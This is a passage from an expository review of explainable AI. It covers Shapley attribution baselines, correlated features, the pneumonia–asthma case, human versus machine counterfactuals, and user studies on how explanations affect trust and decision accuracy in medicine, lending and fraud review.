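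Equal scores would not satisfy the lawyer either, because they do not show whether the conditions work together or separately. With the second baseline, each condition would also get half the credit if the bank refused anyone who met *either* condition, a rule that would exclude every applicant without a dispute. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Miller, who reviewed social-science research on explanation. A person will accept that a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, and separate weights for legs and wings cannot express this.

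The fault here is in the method or in not reporting its baseline. One fix is to choose the baseline that matches the lawyer's question. Another is to use abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee an output. For this applicant, the only such set is "in arrears and no dispute", because arrears alone would not rule out a dispute. Under the "either" rule, each fact alone would be a complete explanation.

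But the model may also have missed the exception. If few past applicants disputed a debt, a network could learn to refuse everyone in arrears and still be very accurate. Steging and colleagues trained networks on Dutch tort law that were very accurate even though they ignored conditions of the law. That law has exceptions of the same form, such as the rule that breaching a statutory duty is unlawful unless there is a justification. To find out whether the bank's model has learned its exception, someone has to test it on applicants who are in arrears and dispute the debt. If it refuses them too, the fix is to add more such cases to the training data.

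### Features that go together

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example of how correlation affects an explanation. A model has two inputs, each of which records a fair coin flip as 0 or 1. The flips always match, and the model outputs the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. The explanation has to divide that 0.5 between the two inputs.

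One definition of the Shapley value ignores the link between the inputs. Revealing the second flip leaves the first unknown, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The other definition includes the link, so revealing either flip also reveals the other, and the expected output rises to 1.

| Order | Link broken: first flip, second flip | Link kept: first flip, second flip |
|---|---|---|
| First flip revealed first | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
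| Second flip revealed first | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of attribution (interventional Shapley values) "true to the model", because it credits only features the model uses. They call the second (observational or conditional Shapley values) "true to the data", because it also credits features that carry the same information as those the model uses.

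This is one way an explanation can cite an applicant's income when the bank's model used only her postcode. If postcode and income always went together in the bank's records, an attribution that was true to the data would give income half the credit. The officer would see a reason she accepts, although changing the income in the file would not change the score. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a model they trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it got credit under the observational definition even though the model had never used it.

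Crediting an unused feature is sometimes helpful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive feature, through correlated features, even after the developers have removed it. An observational attribution can reveal this dependence. For example, the bank could include race in the explanation of a model that does not use it, to see whether the postcode is a proxy for race.

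They argue that the right definition depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by the interventional and observational definitions, then set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. For biology, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of those 40, because the model had tended to use only one gene from each correlated group.

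The result of the loan test was almost certain in advance because, for a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average and everything else stays fixed. But real applicants cannot always change one thing at a time. Someone who earns more may also borrow less, and then both changes would affect the model's score.

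Researchers have disagreed for years over which definition is right. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional definition because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, because breaking the links between features means evaluating the model on cases that never occur, such as different results from two coin flips that always match. A complex model may behave erratically on such cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious problems, since keeping the links requires another model of how the features are related.

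*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third definition, which also credits a feature for its indirect effects. If low income leads to high debt and the model uses only debt, income gets some of the credit. This is closer to how an officer might describe the applicant's situation, but it requires knowing which features cause which. In *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), no definition is correct in general, and the choice depends on the question the user is asking.

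An attribution that is true to the data is the wrong method for a refused applicant who wants to know what the model used. In other cases the problem is in the human reference. An officer who sees both "missed payments" and "months behind" in a file may mark only one, because citing both would be repetitive, and the model may use the other. Comparing groups of features instead of single ones removes this mismatch. In the coin example, the pair gets 0.5 under both definitions. But a group should contain only features that are equally acceptable as reasons. Grouping income with postcode would hide which of the two the model used, and the bank needs to know that.

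### Patterns that predict without causing

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 at separating patients who died from those who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced one that assigned *lower* risk to patients with a history of asthma.

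The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died at a lower rate than patients overall. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary treatment but only 5% die with intensive care, compared with 11% of all patients. A model trained on these outcomes learns the 5% death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the intensive care that had kept asthmatic patients' death rate low.

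The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks had too. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

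Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests. It learned the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

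Some of the other factors the model used describe what doctors did rather than the patient's condition. A missing result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. A doctor would not give "nobody ordered the test" as a reason why a patient is likely to survive, even though it helps predict survival. The child welfare screeners saw the same kind of pattern when missing dates of birth were listed as protective.

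In the asthma case, the explanation is faithful, since the readable model's curves are the model itself. The doctor is also right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Whether the model is at fault depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who need to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The human reference should record which question the doctor was answering, because "Which patients died?" and "Which patients would die if we sent them home?" have different correct answers. The comparison must also include the direction of each effect, because a top-three overlap would count asthma as a match even though it lowers the risk in the model and raises it in the doctor's judgement.

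Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the feature and retraining the model is less reliable, because the model can use correlated features instead. Wheezing, for example, is one of the 46 features and could carry some of the same information. The best repair would use data on what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data.

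### Pixels, words and whole objects

People's reasons usually refer to objects, events and concepts, while many explanation methods score pixels or fragments of words. This is partly why lawyers could make so little sense of the extracts from human rights cases, which often broke off mid-clause. A score for a small unit does not show what the unit represents in the model, so the reader supplies a meaning.

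The meaning a reader gives to the highlighted words may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg guessed a word-picking model's decisions from the positions of its chosen words, and separately from the selected text's length, amount of punctuation and number of capital letters. On film reviews, the second method was right 57.8% of the time, against 51.2% when the same counts came from the whole review. The selection made the counts more informative, whether or not the model used them, but a reader who saw "disappointed" highlighted next to a comma would probably ignore the comma.

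Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, compared people's counterfactuals with those generated by four methods. They took 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified and asked 42 computer science students to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more people edited 30 misclassified doodles of things such as bicycles and pizzas.

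On the digits, three of the methods changed the images much less than people did. The students who were trying to make minimal changes altered less than the others, but still much more than these methods. People turned one doodle, which the network had mistaken for a mushroom, into a recognisable helicopter by adding rotor blades. The methods that produced a counterfactual altered a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice.

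The network also gave the intended digit a higher probability in the human versions. Averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, the probability was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the three methods that made small changes. The fourth method, Revise, redraws the image with a generative model. Its changes were about as large as people's, or larger, depending on the measure of distance, but the probability was only 0.33. Larger changes alone are therefore not enough to imitate people's edits, which tended to add features typical of the intended object.

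The human versions were probably less typical than they appear in the study. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edits of each image before comparing them with the methods' output, and an average of many drawings tends to look more typical than any one of them. The task also favoured large changes, because the students had to help the program get the label right and had little way of knowing how small a change would be enough.

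The results also do not show that the methods were wrong about the network. If changing a few pixels imperceptibly switches the network's label from mushroom to helicopter, a counterfactual that shows this change correctly reveals that the network is fragile. A counterfactual that adds rotor blades shows what a helicopter should have, but it doesn't reveal that fragility. A developer needs the pixel version and should repair the network. For someone who wants to know which visible features would change the result, the method is at fault and should search over changes to whole parts of the object.

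This is difficult to automate. Three of the four methods already included a component meant to keep the altered image realistic, and none matched people well. The usual fix for attributions is to add up the scores within a word, phrase or region. Naming the resulting group makes a further claim about the model, which researchers can test by changing everything the name covers. For example, if they call a group of pixels "rotor blades", adding or removing the blades should change the output.

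### A few reasons, chosen for a contrast

An attribution method can score every feature in a file, whereas people usually mention a few. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Miller's review, describe everyday explanations as contrastive (people explain why one thing happened rather than another), selective (they cite a small part of the full set of causes) and social (they adapt the explanation to the listener).

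When a loan officer explains why she refused an applicant, she might be comparing the application with any of several others. If the bank accepted the same applicant last year, she will mention what has changed since then, such as a missed payment. If it has just accepted the applicant's brother, who also missed a payment, she will mention a difference between the two, such as income. Both answers are correct, and both leave out facts that are the same in the two cases being compared. A Shapley baseline is also a point of comparison, which is why changing it changed the credit assigned to each feature in the arrears example. Many methods use the average applicant as the baseline, but the officer may never have considered that comparison.

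Jacovi and Goldberg propose contrastive highlights, which show the evidence for the model's answer over a particular alternative. Their model predicts from the whole text and then selects the words to highlight. Because the highlight supports a decision already made, readers are less likely to mistake it for a summary on which the model based its prediction.

People are also selective about which features they change. *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites earlier psychological research which found that people imagining how an accident could have been avoided do not spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. In their own study, Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge drivers to be over the legal alcohol limit. Participants understood explanations based on categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more readily than those based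 on quantities, such as body weight. The study tested understanding, and participants did not write their own counterfactuals. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports the same advantage for categories in two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people.

Counterfactuals of the kind people find easier are rare in the data. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, searched seven datasets for pairs of cases that had different outcomes but differed in only a few features. Among 1,000 German credit cases, they found only three pairs that differed in at most three features, at least one of them a category. In another credit dataset with 690 cases, they found none, even when they allowed five differences. They propose turning quantities into categories before showing the explanation, for example by describing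 a credit score as "bad" or "good".

Describing a score as "bad" or "good" makes an explanation easier to follow but less exact. An applicant who hears that her score must go from "bad" to "good" still doesn't know how far it has to rise. A reason that is easy to understand may also be useless to the person it concerns. One example is a woman weighing 90 kilograms who drank five units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit.

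| Their label | What would have put her under the limit |
|---|---|
| "Good" | Weighing 100 kilograms and drinking over an hour and a half |
| "Better" | Being a man |
| "Bad" | Being a man and drinking four units over three hours on a full stomach |

They call the last one bad because it changes four features at once. Each of the three includes at least one thing she could not have done differently that evening.

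When an explanation includes more features than a person mentioned, it is often because the person left out reasons she would readily accept. Researchers could first ask her for her main reasons, then have her mark each remaining item in the file as an acceptable reason, an unacceptable reason or irrelevant. An attribution to an acceptable item would then no longer count as a mismatch, but one to an unacceptable item, such as the postcode, still would. Researchers should also have the person and the method explain the same contrast, and allow both the same number of reasons.

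## Do people decide better when an explanation matches their own reasoning?

Suppose a credit officer reads an explanation that names debt and income, the same two reasons she would have given. She may trust the model more, feel more confident in her own decisions, or make correct decisions more often. Researchers measure these effects separately because trust and confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same.

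### What laypeople and experts base their trust on

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied the faithfulness of explanations independently of their agreement with expert knowledge. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each classifier supposedly had an accuracy of 97%. The researchers invented its explanation, which consisted of a highlighted region of the image and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. They highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and set the score very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

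One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays, where the doctors were the experts. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught this to the students but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. The table shows how much average trust rose when one part of the explanation improved and the other stayed the same.

| Improvement in the explanation | Experts, X-rays | Experts, butterflies | Laypeople, X-rays | Laypeople, butterflies |
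|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant region, high faithfulness score | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Relevant region, low faithfulness score | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| High faithfulness score, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| High faithfulness score, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Experts were right to care about the region when the faithfulness score was high, because it showed what the classifier used. At a score of 0.05, the region gave almost no information about the classifier, yet moving it to the relevant place still raised the doctors' trust by 1.11 points. All four effects of the region on experts were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

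Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness instead. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant (the 0.80 for butterflies), and neither of the two X-ray comparisons was. The doctors may also have given faithfulness some weight, since a high score raised their trust by 0.82 when the region was relevant, though this narrowly missed the strict threshold for significance. The experiment also made faithfulness unusually easy to judge by giving it as a single number, and it did not measure whether trust led to better decisions.

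### Dermatologists' trust and accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured trust, confidence and accuracy together. 116 clinicians first diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles alone, choosing their reasons from a list of recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. They then diagnosed images with the help of an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and its reasons. The system had learned from images annotated by dermatologists and took its reasons from the same list.

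The system's diagnosis raised the clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding its reasons raised accuracy only to 73.2%, a further increase that could easily be due to chance. But with the reasons, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

The clinicians' reasons overlapped with the system's about as much as with one another's (an average F1 of 0.27 against 0.28). When a clinician and the system made the same diagnosis, the clinician's trust was barely correlated with how much their reasons overlapped (a rank correlation of 0.087). Trust varied much more with agreement on the diagnosis itself, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed.

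The system's reasons may still have mattered to clinicians despite the weak correlation. Trust may depend more on whether clinicians find a reason acceptable than on whether they had already thought of it. For example, a dermatologist who chose "grey patterns" might readily accept "black dots" once the system pointed them out, even though the overlap would be zero.

Seeing the reasons did not help clinicians reject the system's wrong diagnoses. They agreed with wrong diagnoses 63% of the time without the reasons and 68% with them, though this increase was not statistically significant. Clinicians also trusted the system equally whether it reported high or low certainty.

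In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report that the system's reasons raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. They suggest that the result was better than in the earlier study because the new system was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence reason, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image.

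However, every dermatologist saw the same 16 images first without the reasons and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But even dermatologists who didn't remember the images could have improved through practice or closer attention in the second round. A comparison group that saw the images twice without any reasons would show how much of the gain came from the second look.

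The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with brain scans whose result was closer to that of the first dermatology study. A model's prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant.

### How people overrule wrong advice

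An explanation should be most useful when the model is wrong, because it gives the user a chance to notice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people do this by having 26 participants think aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

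Participants overruled the model by using three kinds of intuition:

- **About the outcome.** One participant ignored the model's prediction for a truck driver because he or she knew that hauling private goods pays well.
- **About the features.** Another noticed that the model had counted the word "university" as evidence for "professor" but had overlooked "adjunct", which suggested a different main job.
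- **About the model's limits.** Participants distrusted a prediction if the model had been wrong about similar people, or if its explanation gave a lot of weight to gender.

Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the model's predictions and an explanation of each one. The model was right on 10 cases and wrong on 6. The explanation was a set of LIME attributions for half of the cases and, for the other half, the two most similar cases in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

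| Accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with LIME attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The two kinds of explanation differed most when a participant's first answer was right and the model was wrong. Participants kept their right answer in 24 of 38 such instances when they saw similar cases, but in only 13 of 31 when they saw attributions.

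In the other 18 cases where people gave up a right answer, their comments show how agreement can mislead. In six, they found the attributions reasonable, sometimes after considering only a few of the features. In eight, they had no strong view and deferred to the model. In four, they disagreed with the attributions but followed the model anyway.

Disagreeing with an explanation also misled people. In six cases, participants abandoned a correct answer that matched the model's, mainly because they objected to something in the attributions, such as the exact weight of a feature.

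The similar cases probably helped partly because they included the true answers, which attributions do not. If the model had misjudged both cases, the participant had good reason to doubt its next prediction. The true answers also taught participants about the task. One participant learned from two examples that biographies mentioning sophisticated art venues tend to belong to professors, and used this to correct the model. The experiment therefore does not show that people understand examples better than attributions when both convey the same information.

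Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. Most participants also had considerable experience with machine learning, and none faced consequences for a wrong answer.

### Fraud analysts under realistic conditions

Fraud analysts make decisions with real costs, and companies later find out which payments were fraudulent. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues asked three professional analysts to review payments to an online shop. The researchers concluded that explanations of a model's fraud score made the analysts significantly more accurate.

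Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, objected that the experiment was too unlike the analysts' normal work. Half of the payments were fraudulent, and the measure of accuracy counted all mistakes equally, regardless of the amount of money involved. They repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments from the same shop. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, matching the actual rate, and the analysts could refer a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.

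The researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions. They estimated that refusing a genuine payment of $100 costs the shop $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and others never return. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, including the longer-term harm of attracting more fraud. A genuine payment of $100 is worth $400 once future purchases are included. With these estimates,

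$$\text{share of revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,R+3\,F}{4\,G}$$

where $R$ is the value of the genuine payments that the analyst refused, $F$ the value of the fraudulent payments that she approved, and $G$ the value of all the genuine payments.

The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Three conditions used real explanation methods: LIME and two methods designed for models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Another gave randomly chosen features as the explanation, and another absurd ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

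| What the analyst saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| Also absurd features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

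The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost, because it mainly prevented wrong refusals, which lose less revenue than missed frauds. The explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and two of them made the analysts significantly slower. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, because they caught only 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% with the score alone. These differences between LIME and the score alone could be due to chance.

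The real explanations still made the analysts more confident, raising the share of decisions they felt sure of by more than 10 percentage points compared with the score alone. With the random and absurd features, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but they made equally good decisions with either.

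The new way of measuring mistakes cannot fully explain why the two experiments reached different conclusions, because ordinary accuracy did not improve in the second one either. The lower fraud rate, the option to refer payments and the larger samples may all have contributed. There were only three analysts, so their habits could also have affected the results. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the random and absurd features last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned by then to ignore unhelpful explanations.

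Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice among their eight Shapley variants matters to users. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. In 3,735 reviews, they judged whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of any explanation shown.

The table gives odds ratios for six of the variants, adjusted for case difficulty and the person's experience. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across the variants.

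| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values typical of similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the model's output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| The feature's average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases with a particular range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
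| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight explanation variants significantly improved accuracy. People reported higher confidence with each of the eight than without an explanation, though some of the increases were too small to rule out chance. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% chance of reporting high confidence to 61%. The variant people found clearest, with values drawn separately for each feature, was not among the three that raised confidence most.

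The researchers also calculated standard quality scores for the explanations, including tests of faithfulness that remove or restore features. None of these scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. The variant that uses cases with a particular range of outputs concentrated its attributions on the fewest features and did best on the test that restores features, yet people found it confusing.

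Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In their study, confidence rose but accuracy did not fall, so the results show the conditions for this bias more clearly than the bias itself. The earlier fraud experiment did not find it either. Analysts were more confident with explanations than with the score alone, but they referred about as many payments to a senior colleague in both cases.

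Neither experiment recorded the analysts' own reasons, so neither can show whether explanations that matched those reasons helped more than the others.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises a study in which explanations made decisions worse. Participants did a simplified version of a conference organiser's task, matching papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse choices than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP failed to highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right document from the others. People chose better when the researchers instead highlighted similar passages in the two documents, a method that does not explain the model.

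### How much an explanation could improve a decision

An explanation may fail to help because it contains nothing the user needs, or because the user does not make good use of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They calculate how well an ideal user would do with a given piece of information. This user knows how likely each outcome is in the light of the information and always chooses the action with the best expected result:

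$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the information, $a$ the action, $s$ the true state, and $u(a,s)$ the value of taking that action in that state. $R_\varnothing$ is the best average result without information about the individual case.

An ideal user who has all the features and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is calculated from them. Explanations can therefore improve decisions only if people overlook or misjudge information they already have. Guo and colleagues measure the potential gain from using the features perfectly as $R_X-R_\varnothing$, where $X$ is all the features, which is the same for every explanation. An explanation $Z$ could by itself provide $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ of that gain.

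In the bank's two-feature example, the model predicts a default risk of 10% for applicants with neither problem, 20% for those with low income alone, 30% for those with high debt alone and 60% for those with both. Suppose the four types of applicant are equally common. A loan earns the bank £100 if the applicant repays it and loses £300 if she defaults. Lending to someone with a 10% risk earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = £60 on average. For the other three types, the averages are £20, −£20 and −£140.

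| Information | Best policy | Average result per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse everyone | £0 |
| Whether income is low | Lend unless it is | (60 − 20) / 4 = £10 |
| Whether debt is high | Lend unless it is | (60 + 20) / 4 = £20 |
| Both | Lend at 10% and 20% risk | (60 + 20) / 4 = £20 |

Suppose a loan officer has the whole file and the model's score but decides by income alone, which earns £10 per applicant. Any explanation could add at most another £10. An accurate explanation that reports only whether low income raised the predicted risk would match her reasoning perfectly but add nothing. Another accurate explanation, reporting only whether high debt raised the predicted risk, would not match her reasoning at all but could add the full £10.

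If $A$ is the decision she makes without the explanation, the explanation's own contribution beyond what she already uses is

$$R_{A\cup Z}-R_A$$

The possible gain is £0 from the income explanation and £10 from the debt explanation. An experiment can then measure how much of that £10 officers gain. If their average result rose from £10 to £14, they would have gained £4, or two fifths of what was possible.

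Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps over random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and none of them changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. A small trial without explanations could have shown this in advance.

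The method requires someone to put a value on every outcome, which is easier for a bank's profits than for a missed cancer or a child wrongly taken from home. The method also doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation that named high debt could help a loan officer make better lending decisions even if the model had ignored debt, because debt predicts default.
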